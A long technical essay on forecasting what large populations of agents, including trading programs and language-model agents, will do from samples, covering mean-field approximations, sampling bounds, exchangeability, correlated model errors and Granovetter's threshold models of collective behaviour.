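# Predicting what a large population of agents will do from a sample of them

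## The question and the terms it needs

Predicting a population from a sample means working out what a large group of agents will do together after examining only some of them. For example, ten thousand trading agents, which are programs that buy and sell shares for their owners, might all be about to act on the same news. A regulator wants to know whether the price will collapse but can examine only two hundred of the programs. The question is whether two hundred are enough to predict what will happen.

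The regulator can estimate the share of sellers from a sample if every program has already settled on its order and none will look at what the others do. If the regulator draws two hundred programs at random and counts the sellers, the result will be within about seven percentage points of the share among all ten thousand, nineteen times out of twenty. But some trading programs sell because the price is falling, and the price is falling because others sold. The sample then shows what the programs would do at first, which can be a poor guide to what they end up doing. Ordinary polling theory covers the case where nobody reacts. When agents react to one another, the regulator also needs a model of how they react, and most of the tools for that come from game theory.

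N is the number of agents in the population, and k is the number sampled. In the regulator's case, N = 10,000 and k = 200.

### Agents, configurations and games

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses an action: a driver, a bidding program, a warehouse robot, or a language-model agent, meaning a program in which a large language model chooses the actions. An agent can also have a state, such as holding shares or holding cash. Its strategy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. (Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, say "policy" for the same thing.)

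The population-level configuration is the share of the population in each state or choosing each action. If 6,200 of the trading agents wait, 2,800 sell and 1,000 buy, the configuration is 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. Many authors call it the empirical distribution. It leaves out which agent did what, which doesn't matter if the price depends only on how many agents sell, but matters a great deal if one of the sellers owns half the shares.

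In game theory, a game is any situation where one player's payoff depends on what others choose. In a symmetric anonymous game, all players have the same actions available, and a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many players choose each action, called the configuration. In their survey *Learning in Mean Field Games*, Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022) write this payoff as r(a, m), where a is the player's own action and m is the configuration.

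Commuting gives a small example, similar to one the economist Arthur Pigou used in 1920. Each morning 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. The wide road takes 30 minutes however many use it. The narrow road takes 10 minutes when empty, and each driver on it adds 0.04 minutes to everyone's trip there, so the trip takes 10 + 40x minutes if a share x of the drivers choose it. A game where an option gets worse as more players pick it is called a congestion game. This one is symmetric because all the drivers have the same two roads, and anonymous because each driver cares how many others are on the narrow road, not which ones.

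Suppose 800 drivers take the narrow road. Their trip lasts 42 minutes, and any one of them could move to the wide road and save 12. With 500 drivers on the narrow road both trips last 30 minutes, and nobody can do better by moving alone. That is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no single player gains by changing alone. (With 499 drivers on the narrow road nobody gains by moving either.)

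Exploitability measures how far a situation is from equilibrium. It is the most that a single player could gain by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs:

exploitability = largest value, over players i and strategies s, of [payoff to i from s − payoff to i from its present strategy]

With 800 drivers on the narrow road, the exploitability is 12 minutes, and at the equilibrium it is zero. Some papers call the same quantity regret. Laurière and colleagues point out that it is useful in practice because it can be computed from just one player's best reply to the present situation, without first finding the equilibrium.

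An equilibrium forecast need not describe a good outcome. If only 250 drivers took the narrow road, the average trip would last 27.5 minutes instead of 30, but each driver on the wide road would then have a reason to switch. The forecast also assumes that players pursue their own payoff competently. Zero exploitability means that nobody has a reason to change their choice, but whether real drivers, trading programs or language models ever reach an equilibrium is an empirical question.

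### Why nobody solves the full problem

The road game takes one line of algebra because each driver acts once and has no state. The problem grows very quickly when agents have states and make repeated decisions. If each agent has S states and A actions, one agent has S × A possible combinations and N agents together have (S × A)^N. Standard learning methods keep a table of the expected reward for each joint combination. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) starts from the difficulty that this table grows exponentially with the number of agents.

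Suppose each trading agent has two states (shares or cash) and three actions (buy, sell, wait), which makes six combinations per agent. A table of every joint combination for 10,000 agents has 6 to the power 10,000 entries, a number with 7,782 digits. Adding one agent makes the table six times larger.

Tracking only the configuration makes the table much smaller, because it no longer matters which agent is in which state. The table's size grows roughly as N^(S × A). For the traders, that is still about 10^24, and Anand and colleagues consider such tables prohibitive when N is large.

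Solving for the best behaviour requires the table, but simulating the population once takes only N decisions per time step. Even that can be too many when each decision is a call to a large language model, since ten thousand agents over a hundred steps make a million calls.

### The mean-field approximation

The usual way around the problem is the mean-field approximation: replace an agent's interactions with every other agent by its interaction with the population's average distribution. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who list stock-market trading agents among the cases too large for direct methods, set it out for learning agents. Let g(aᵢ, aⱼ) be what agent i gets from its own action aᵢ when it meets agent j's action aⱼ. Then

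(1/N) Σⱼ g(aᵢ, aⱼ) ≈ g(aᵢ, ā), where ā = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ

On the left are N separate interactions, on the right a single one with an imaginary average agent. (Yang and colleagues average over an agent's neighbours, which may be fewer than the whole population.)

To justify the formula, we write each action as the average plus a deviation, aⱼ = ā + δⱼ, and expand g around ā. The terms proportional to δⱼ add up to zero because deviations from an average always do. The remaining terms depend on the squares of the deviations and on how sharply g curves. If g is a straight line in aⱼ, these terms are zero and the formula is exact. If g curves, Yang and colleagues bound the error by a constant M that measures the curvature, and they expect the remaining terms to cancel when the neighbours are alike.

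That expectation seems too optimistic for some functions. Suppose the harm one trader suffers from another equals the square of the other's order, and that half the orders are for 0 shares and half for 2. The average harm is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, but the approximation squares the average order and gives 1, half the true value. Adding traders does not help, because the leftover terms all have the same sign, so they don't cancel.

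In a symmetric anonymous game, payoffs already depend only on the configuration, so this first step introduces no error. The approximation comes in the second step, which treats the configuration as fixed when it actually varies randomly. Suppose each of the 1,000 drivers tosses a coin to choose a road. About 500 take the narrow road, but on a typical morning the count is off by about 16, which changes the trip by about 40 seconds. A mean-field calculation ignores this variation and sets the share to exactly one half. On average, a driver who follows it and tosses a coin takes 10/N minutes longer than one who always takes the wide road. The difference is one minute with ten drivers and 0.6 seconds with 1,000.

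The drivers' coin tosses have to be independent. If all 1,000 drivers follow one navigation app that tosses a single coin for everybody, the narrow road is either full or empty, and increasing N will not bring the share near one half. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026), a recent application to agents who learn by playing against their neighbours, formally assumes that the neighbours' random choices are independent of each other given the population's average strategy. This is a strong assumption for ten thousand trading agents built on the same model and reading the same headline.

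### Where mean-field games came from

A mean-field game is the limit of a symmetric anonymous game as the number of players grows without bound. Game theorists had studied games with infinitely many players since the 1960s, mostly games in which everyone acts once. In the mid-2000s two groups extended the idea to players who act over time.

Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from statistical mechanics, the physics of very many particles, and applied the approach to economics and finance. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, came from control engineering and were motivated partly by problems in wireless power control and road traffic. They started from the premise that any one agent has a negligible influence on another, while the mass of agents has a significant one.

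Huang and colleagues look for a strategy and a mass behaviour that are consistent with each other. They assume a mass behaviour, find the best strategy for one agent facing it, and check that agents who all follow that strategy produce the assumed behaviour. On the two roads, a guess of 80 per cent on the narrow road fails the check, because every driver's best reply is the wide road. A guess of 50 per cent passes. Huang and colleagues also allow several classes of agent, provided that the proportion in each class approaches a fixed value as the population grows.

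Real populations are finite, so the answer for infinitely many players is useful only if it carries over to them. Under suitable conditions, if all N players adopt the mean-field equilibrium strategy, their exploitability tends to zero as N grows. However, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, construct games in which the number of players needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the length of the game.

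### Three things "using a sample" can mean

The regulator can use a budget of two hundred agents in three quite different ways, and researchers use the word "sample" for all three.

**Observing k agents of a running population** means watching some of the agents without intervening and estimating the configuration from them. For example, the regulator might watch two hundred of the ten thousand. Random-sample estimates work this way, as does any attempt to judge a crowd from some of its members. This is hard when the outcome depends on one person, because a random sample of two hundred from ten thousand has a 2 per cent chance of including that person. Observation also shows only what is happening now. Someone who counts cars on the narrow road learns today's share, but not what would happen if the city widened the road.

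**Running a smaller system of k agents.** The regulator builds a market with two hundred traders and runs it. Economists who simulate markets do this when they analyse a large game as one with fewer players, and so do researchers who study social dilemmas in small groups or have groups of language models of different sizes agree on a word. The smaller system needs careful scaling. If ten drivers use the original two roads, the narrow one never fills up. The trip takes 10.4 minutes even with all ten on it, so they all take it, and the forecast for the city is 100 per cent. If each driver instead counts as a hundred cars, four or five of the ten take the narrow road, which is about right. The correct scaling is obvious in the road game but much less clear for language models in conversation.

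The regulator can **measure how one agent responds and compute the rest**. It puts a single agent in many situations, records its response function (the probability that it takes an action, given what it sees others doing), and calculates what a population of such agents would do. Mean-field forecasts work this way, as does research on language models that follow the majority and on posts spreading through networks of agents, where much depends on how likely one agent is to pass a post on. A simulated city in which a few agents represent millions also fits best here.

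This is the only one of the three that can answer the road-widening question without building anything. If widening halves the delay each car adds, the narrow road takes 10 + 20x minutes, drivers keep joining until all of them are on it, and the trip still lasts 30 minutes. The weak point is the measured response. Suppose the one driver tested switches roads for any saving, while most people switch only to save at least five minutes. Then on the original roads, any share of drivers on the narrow road between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent can persist, and the forecast of 50 per cent is far too precise.

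Some methods use one sample to stand in for the population during training and others to observe it at run time. Anand and colleagues study a cooperative system in which one central agent and N others pursue a shared reward. During training, their algorithm picks k of the N agents, ignores the rest, and learns a strategy for the small system. When the full system runs, the central agent draws a new random sample of k of the N agents at every step and acts on what it observes of them. Each of the N agents does the same with k − 1 of the other N − 1. The controller's performance depends on both kinds of sample.

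## Estimating what a large population is doing from a random sample

Suppose that all ten thousand trading programs have made a final decision to buy, sell or wait. As before, 2,800 of them are selling, but the regulator doesn't know that. The regulator wants to estimate the share of sellers to within three percentage points at a confidence level of 95 per cent. The confidence level is the probability that a random sample gives an estimate within that margin of the true share. The only randomness is in which programs are sampled, because the programs have already decided.

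### How many agents to draw

Give every seller the value 1 and every other program the value 0, so that the average over the population is the share of sellers. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how often a random sample of k programs can be off by ε or more:

P(|sample share − true share| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²)

The factor 2 is there because the sample can err upwards or downwards. Setting ε = 0.03 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

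k = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.03²) = 3.689 / 0.0018 ≈ 2,050

Textbooks usually state the inequality for independent draws, in which the same program can turn up twice, but a regulator would not examine any program twice. Hoeffding showed that the inequality also holds for draws without replacement, because their averages spread no more widely than averages of independent draws (recalled in Bardenet and Maillard, 2015, *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*). In 1974 Serfling tightened the bound by proving that k in the exponent can be replaced by the larger number k / (1 − (k−1)/N). With N = 10,000, the regulator then needs 1,701 programs instead of 2,050.

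Pollsters use a smaller number because they accept an approximation. The average of k independent draws follows a bell curve closely once k reaches a few hundred, and its variance is p(1−p)/k, where p is the true share. Nineteen times out of twenty a bell curve stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Since p is unknown, pollsters assume the worst case, p = 1/2, where p(1−p) reaches its maximum of 1/4:

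k = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

Drawing without replacement multiplies the variance by the finite-population correction, (N−k)/(N−1). This factor is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the population and reaches 0 when the regulator has examined everybody. Including it in the calculation gives k = 1,067 / (1 + 1,066/N), which is 965 for N = 10,000.

The sample size rises from 965 to 1,701 because the larger one comes with a guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality and Serfling's refinement hold for every population and every k, while the bell curve is a good approximation that becomes poor when the share is close to 0 or 1. For the regulator's two hundred programs, the bell curve gives the familiar error of about 7 points, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only 9.6 points.

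A regulator that knows few programs are selling can use a smaller sample. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the range, and when the true share is 10 per cent it requires a sample of 820 programs, compared with 2,050 under Hoeffding's. When the share is one half, it requires about 2,130, slightly more than Hoeffding's. A regulator rarely knows the variance in advance, but Bardenet and Maillard derive a version that estimates it from the sample.

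### Three shares at once, and a larger population

The regulator may want the whole configuration: the shares buying, selling and waiting, all within three points at once. Each share has its own chance of a bad draw, and the chance that at least one of them is bad is at most the sum of the three. Statisticians call this the union bound. It puts a 3 in front of Hoeffding's inequality, so

k = ln(3 × 2/0.05) / 0.0018 = 4.787 / 0.0018 ≈ 2,660

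This is more than necessary because the three shares add up to one, so their errors depend on one another. Since k grows logarithmically with the number of actions, having a hundred possible actions instead of three would raise it only to about 4,610.

The size of the population matters even less. The sample needed for one share within three points is:

| Agents in the population (N) | Serfling's guarantee | Bell curve with finite-population correction |
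|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 517 |
| 10,000 | 1,701 | 965 |
| 100,000 | 2,009 | 1,056 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,046 | 1,066 |

If the regulator's population were a hundred times larger, the regulator would need to sample only about a hundred more programs, according to the normal approximation. This is because the population size N affects the error only through the finite-population correction. Removing a thousand agents from a population of a million hardly changes what is left, so the draws are almost independent, and the error of their average depends almost entirely on the sample size k and the proportion p.

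All of this assumes that every program has the same chance of selection. Suppose the regulator's list covers only 9,000 programs, of which 1,800 sell, and the 1,000 unlisted programs all sell. The true share is 28 per cent, but samples from the list will centre on 20 per cent, and examining all 9,000 listed programs would give the same figure. An estimate within three points can also miss a small group. If five programs in ten thousand are selling, a sample of 965 contains none of them about 60 per cent of the time. A three-point margin is too wide near a tipping point, a value at which a small change makes the collective outcome jump.

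Hoeffding's inequality also contains the range of the quantity. The full exponent is −2kε²/(b−a)², where a and b are the smallest and largest values in the population. For a share, b − a is 1. For the average number of shares sold per program it could be thousands, and since the required sample grows with the square of the range, one very large trader can make sampling useless. (A controller that acts on sampled agents needs yet another kind of bound, on the performance of the policy it has learned.)

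### From today's run to the next one

To predict what the same programs will do tomorrow, a regulator who has measured today's sellers needs an assumption about how the programs choose.

Prediction is easiest when each program sells with probability p, whatever the others do, and p is the same tomorrow. Among ten thousand such programs, the share that sells varies from day to day by about half a percentage point, so a sample of 1,067 that estimates today's share to within 3 points estimates tomorrow's to within about 3.2.

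Exchangeability is a weaker assumption. Agents are exchangeable when swapping any of them leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. Programs that run the same model on the same instructions are exchangeable if nothing distinguishes their positions. Programs of different kinds become exchangeable once somebody numbers them at random, because each is then equally likely to be "program 17". Exchangeable agents can still be strongly dependent, like the drivers whose navigation app tosses one coin for everybody.

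In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no choices behaves as if somebody first drew a probability p at random and each agent then independently chose yes with probability p. The choices are dependent only because the agents share the same p.

The conclusion of de Finetti's theorem can fail for finite populations. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, repeat a counterexample by Persi Diaconis, which can be described as a market with two traders. One buys and the other sells, and each is equally likely to be the buyer, so the traders are exchangeable. If they chose independently given a shared probability p of buying, the chance that both buy would be the average of p². They never both buy, so p would always have to be 0. Similarly, the chance that both sell would be the average of (1−p)²,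 and they never both sell, so p would always have to be 1. No distribution of p satisfies both conditions.

The failure shrinks when the two traders belong to a large market. In 1980 Diaconis and Freedman proved the finite de Finetti theorem. Take N exchangeable agents with c possible actions, and look at any k of them. Their joint behaviour differs from that of k independent draws from a common but random distribution by at most

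ck / N

in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. (Gavalakis and colleagues print 2ck/N because they define the distance as twice that difference.) With three actions, the bound for 200 agents out of 10,000 is 0.06.

The proof relies on sampling. Once we fix how many of the 10,000 traders buy, sell and wait, every way of assigning these actions to them is equally likely, because the traders are exchangeable. The actions of any k traders are then distributed like the colours of k balls drawn without replacement from an urn of 10,000 balls in three colours. When k is small compared with the population size N, this is nearly the same as drawing with replacement, which would make the actions independent. The common random distribution in the theorem is therefore given by the proportions of the whole population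 that buy, sell and wait, which may vary from run to run.

When every agent could act differently from every other, the limit on the number of actions is lost and the error grows like k²/N, roughly the chance that k draws with replacement hit the same agent twice. With few actions the bound can be tightened. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, measure the error by relative entropy, the average over P of ln(P/Q), which is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical. They obtain the bound

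(c−1)k(k−1) / (2(N−1)(N−k+1))

which is of order (k/N)². For 200 agents out of 10,000 it comes to about 0.0004. A standard conversion, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a total variation distance of at most 0.014, a quarter of the figure from ck/N.

One run gives the regulator one draw of the common distribution. A thousand agents are enough to estimate that draw well, but they provide no information about how different the next draw might be. To learn that, the regulator needs other runs or a reason to believe that the common distribution hardly varies.

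### When interacting agents still behave independently

Physicists who studied gases found a reason why one run can be a good guide to the next. Suppose that agents start out independent and then influence one another, each responding only to the average of the others. This influence makes them dependent, but if the number of agents N is large, any two of them affect each other very little. Any fixed number of agents therefore stay almost independent, each following the mean-field distribution. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, because the initial statistical independence ("chaos") persists over time. It is equivalent to the population's configuration settling on one fixed distribution as N grows, so different runs of a large population give nearly the same configuration.

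How good depends on the rate. Lacker (2021), in *Hierarchies, Entropy, and Quantitative Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Diffusions*, studied agents whose state is a continuous quantity, such as a trader's estimate of what a share is worth. Agent i's state Xᵢ changes according to

dXᵢ = [ b₀(Xᵢ) + (1/(N−1)) Σⱼ b(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) ] dt + dWᵢ

Here b₀ is the agent's own tendency, b(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) is the push it receives from agent j, and Wᵢ is random noise that is independent across agents. Lacker proved that the relative entropy between the joint distribution of k agents and that of k independent copies of the mean-field agent is of order (k/N)², which gives an error of order k/N in total variation. Earlier methods had given only an error of order √(k/N), which many researchers apparently believed was the best possible. Lacker also gave an example with linear pushes where the relative entropy is of order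 (k/N)², so the rate cannot be improved in general.

The theorem has four assumptions:

1. With the population's distribution held fixed, the equation for the agents has exactly one solution from each starting point.
2. The variance of the push between two agents is finite.
3. A small change in the population's distribution changes the average push only slightly. The square of the change in the push is at most a constant γ times the relative entropy between the old and new distributions.
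4. The agents start almost independent, with a relative entropy of order (k/N)² or less at time zero.

Assumption 3 is the hardest to satisfy. It holds if the push is bounded, even if it jumps. It also holds if the functions b₀ and b have a finite Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which a function can magnify a difference in its input) and the starting distribution has thin enough tails.

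The proof follows the k watched agents through time. Their motion depends on the push they receive from the other N−k, which depends on how one more agent behaves given the k. So the growth of the error for k agents depends on the error for k + 1, whose growth depends on the error for k + 2, and so on up to N, where a crude estimate is enough to end the chain.

The rate is good, but the constant in front of it can be enormous because it contains the factor exp(6γT), where T is the length of time. Suppose agents start independent and influence each other with a strength of at most 1, in the units of the equation, for one unit of time. Then γ = 2, and Lacker's formula bounds the relative entropy by about 15.6 million × (k/N)². For one agent out of 10,000 the bound is 0.16, and for ten agents it is 15.6, which is too large to give any information. Lacker notes that the constant is not the best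 possible, so the error in real populations may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee an accurate forecast for ten thousand trading programs. It also doesn't cover their choices among buying, selling and waiting, because it applies to continuous states with continuous noise.

Lacker and Le Flem (2022) showed in *Sharp Uniform-in-Time Propagation of Chaos* that the (k/N)² rate holds for all time if the noise is strong enough compared with the interactions. With weak noise, the rate can fail over long periods. Their example is the Kuramoto model, in which each agent is a point on a circle, drawn towards the others. When the attraction is strong, the points cluster. The mean-field equation then has an equilibrium for every place on the circle where the cluster could sit, and nothing in the equation favours one over another. A few sampled points are enough to locate the cluster now,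 but not to predict where it will be in a fresh run.

Populations of language-model agents show the same contrast between measuring one run and predicting the next. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known experiment on human music listeners in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, they ran one population of 1,440 agents who could not see one another's choices, and sixteen populations of 720 who saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. In eight of those sixteen, the most recommended songs were also listed first. Everything else was the same in every population.

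Without social information, two halves of the large population gave each song almost the same share of the recommendations, so a sample from one half would have predicted the other half well. When agents saw the counts, the populations' recommendations diverged. For the eight models without built-in reasoning, the differences between populations were more than twice those among the human listeners, though the comparison is rough because the human task was different. For 12 of the 13 models, when agents saw the counts and the titles were in random order, the first 30 agents in a population predicted its later recommendations better than the 1,440 independent agents did. When the titles were in order of popularity, this was true for all 13.

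The design also suggests why propagation of chaos doesn't apply here. Lacker's agents all act at once, and each contributes a fraction 1/(N−1) of the influence on any other agent. In the song experiment, the tenth agent sees counts produced by only nine others, so an early choice has far more weight than 1/720, and later agents copy it.

### What correlation does to a sample

Correlation between agents' choices does not make a random sample a less accurate measure of what they are doing now, because Hoeffding's inequality and the finite-population correction depend only on the sample being drawn at random. If a single headline makes all ten thousand programs sell, a sample of any size will correctly show 100 per cent selling. Correlation even reduces the sample needed. If any two agents' choices have correlation r over many runs, the average sample needed for a given precision within one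 run is 1 − r times what it would be if their choices were uncorrelated.

The damage is to what one run reveals about others. Let each agent's choice be 1 or 0 with variance v = p(1−p), and let every pair have correlation r. The sum of k choices has variance kv from the agents themselves and k(k−1)rv from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

(v/k) × (1 + (k−1)r)

Independent agents would give v/k. So k correlated agents are worth as many independent ones as

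effective sample size = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced this correction for samples taken in clusters, such as several people from one household. With r = 0.05, a correlation most people would call weak, 1,000 agents count as 1,000/50.95, or about 20 independent agents. All 10,000 also count as about 20, because the result never exceeds 1/r, which is 20 here.

In the regulator's market, suppose the average share of sellers over many days is 28 per cent and r = 0.05. The share on a single day then typically differs from that average by 10 points, even though the regulator can measure that day's share exactly by examining every program. The shares on two different days typically differ by 14 points. In de Finetti's picture, r × p(1−p) is the variance of the common random probability, so anyone with records of past days can estimate r from how much the daily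 share has varied.

Adding days helps much more than examining more programs each day. To estimate the long-run average within three points, the regulator needs 1,067 effective observations in the worst case. Examining 1,000 programs a day yields about 20 effective observations daily, so it takes 55 days and 55,000 examinations. Examining 20 programs a day yields about 10, so it takes about 104 days but only about 2,100 examinations. Neither plan narrows the range of what may happen on any one day.

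The value of r depends on what changes between runs. If the programs read the same headline tomorrow and choose by independent random draws, r is zero, even if they all run the same model. If the headline is different tomorrow, the same programs may be almost perfectly correlated, because they all interpret it the same way. The agents in the song experiment all ran one model, but when they acted alone, their behavior could still be predicted from half of them because the songs never changed.

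### How correlated language models are

Most measurements of correlation among language models use test questions, where each question corresponds to a day. Researchers record which models answer each question wrongly and compute how much their errors overlap.

Repeated answers from one model add little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt, rating each item ten times with each. The correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated combination, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number from 1.81 to 1.89.

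Using several different models helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas we would expect fewer than one such pair if their errors were independent.

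Other studies also find that language models make correlated errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each pick a model at random to screen job applicants and interview the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms' interview decisions were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a legal question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

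Mixing model families can make models' errors less correlated without much reducing how often two models accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this on 15 models with downloadable weights, using each model's internal activity to infer whether it treated a claim as true. The error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs within a family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher. This is because two models also accept the same false claim by coincidence, and how often they do so depends on how accurate each one is.

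Kish's formula takes the correlation r as fixed, but r can change with the size of the group. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) models it as r = cN^(−β) for a group of N agents, with c and β fitted to data. If β is zero, the effective number of agents levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but more slowly than N. When 30 copies of a model debated their answers, β was about zero. Measured by the variety of their answers, the 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.2 agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematics problems. Agents that revised their answers to the mathematics problems without seeing each other's were equivalent to about 6. Fits to groups of at most five agents predicted the results for groups of up to 30 with an average error of 12 per cent or less, so a small pilot can be used to estimate how much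 correlation will reduce the effective number of agents in a larger group.

Agents' choices can be correlated without any communication, because the agents apply the same rule to the same information. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents play the minority game, in which everyone picks one of two sides and the smaller side wins. Some agents ran a stronger model and the rest a weaker one. If each strong agent, deciding alone, spots which side the crowd favours and picks the other with probability q, the correlation between two strong agents is (2q−1)², or 0.36 when q = 0.8. The measured correlation was close to this formula, and when the strong agents made up 55 per cent of the players, they did worse than the weak ones. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the strong agents' advantage, because few choices followed the number. The experiment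 is a pilot, with one pair of models and 11 players.

The average correlation also doesn't determine how bad the worst day can be. Two markets can each have 28 per cent of programs selling on average and a correlation of about 0.05 between every pair, but only one of them may ever crash. In the first, the share of sellers is 18 per cent on half the days and 38 per cent on the others. In the second, it is 26.6 per cent on 98 days out of a hundred, and every program sells on the other two. Both markets have about the same effective sample size. A regulator who samples the second market on an ordinary day will estimate that day's share of sellers correctly but find no evidence that all the programs sometimes sell at once.

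Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations between models' failures do not determine how often all the models fail at once. The paper tested 67 language models, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2 per cent), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3 and 8 per cent.

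## A crowd whose outcome turns on one member

A regulator who samples trading programs can learn what would make each one sell, as well as what it is doing now. Some would sell on the headline alone, others only once a tenth or half of the market has sold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter, a sociologist, used riots as his main example because the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, but he suggested the same model for strikes, elections and people waiting for someone else to leave a dull lecture first. In the basic model, everybody sees how many have joined, thresholds never change, and nobody who has joined drops out. The outcome can therefore be worked out exactly from a complete list of thresholds, but an incomplete list can leave it almost entirely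 uncertain.

### Two crowds that differ by one person

A hundred people stand in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before they will join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have joined.

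If somebody with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks the same window, but everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting before they join. The riot ends with one rioter, although the average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to 49.51.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone in a crowd of N people to join. For every L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. Granovetter's first crowd meets this condition with nobody to spare at any level, so raising any one person's threshold would stop the riot at that point. If the person with threshold 60 needed 61 instead, the riot would stop at 60 people.

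Suppose an observer interviews k people at random and learns their thresholds. The sample includes the changed person with probability k/100, so a sample of fifty leaves them out half the time, and a sample of ninety one time in ten. Even interviewing that person may not help, because in the second crowd they report a threshold of 2, which somebody in the first crowd would also report. The observer has to find both people with threshold 2 to notice the duplicate, and a sample of fifty contains both only a quarter of the time. The same sample estimates the average threshold to within about six points, but the average is practically the same in both crowds.

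Real crowds don't have exactly one person at each threshold. Granovetter also imagined a large city in which 1 per cent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 drawn from it at random. About 37 per cent of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, so nobody riots. Another 14 per cent contain one such person and nobody with threshold 1. Just over half the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, and the city can have a large riot one week and a broken window the next even though nothing about the city has changed.

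The whole crowd rarely riots. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, gives exact probabilities for a crowd with one certain instigator and random thresholds spread evenly over the whole range. The chance that everybody joins is 1/N, where N is the number of people in the crowd. In a crowd of 100, that chance is 1 per cent and the average riot has about 12 participants. In a crowd of 10,000, the average is about 125, little more than 1 per cent of the crowd.

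### The threshold curve of a very large crowd

In a very large crowd a single person no longer matters, and a curve can replace the list. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If a share r(t) has joined by time t, the people rioting at the next step are those whose thresholds are at or below r(t):

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

Participation starts at F(0) and climbs until F(r) = r. On a graph, it stops at the first point where the threshold curve meets the diagonal.

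Granovetter calculated the final size of a riot when people's thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 per cent, counting anything below zero as zero. When the standard deviation is small, few people are willing to start and the riot stays tiny. As the standard deviation increases, the final share of people rioting rises slowly to about 6 per cent, then jumps to nearly 100 per cent when the standard deviation passes about 12.2 points. On a plot of the share willing to riot against the share already rioting, the curve for a standard deviation below that value dips under the diagonal early on, and the riot stops where the two meet. At that value the curve just touches the diagonal, and for larger standard deviations nothing stops the riot until almost everyone has joined.

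An observer who wants to know which side of 12.2 a city is on has to estimate the spread from a sample. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimated spread is σ/√(2k), where σ is the true spread. With 200 interviews and σ = 12.2 that is 0.61 points. The plausible range then runs from about 11 to 13.4, and the forecast from 2 per cent of the city to all of it. Setting the standard error to 0.1 gives

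k = 12.2² / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 7,440

This assumes the mean of 25 is known. If the observer has to estimate it from the same interviews, errors in the estimate also move the jump, and the same precision takes about 13,700 interviews.

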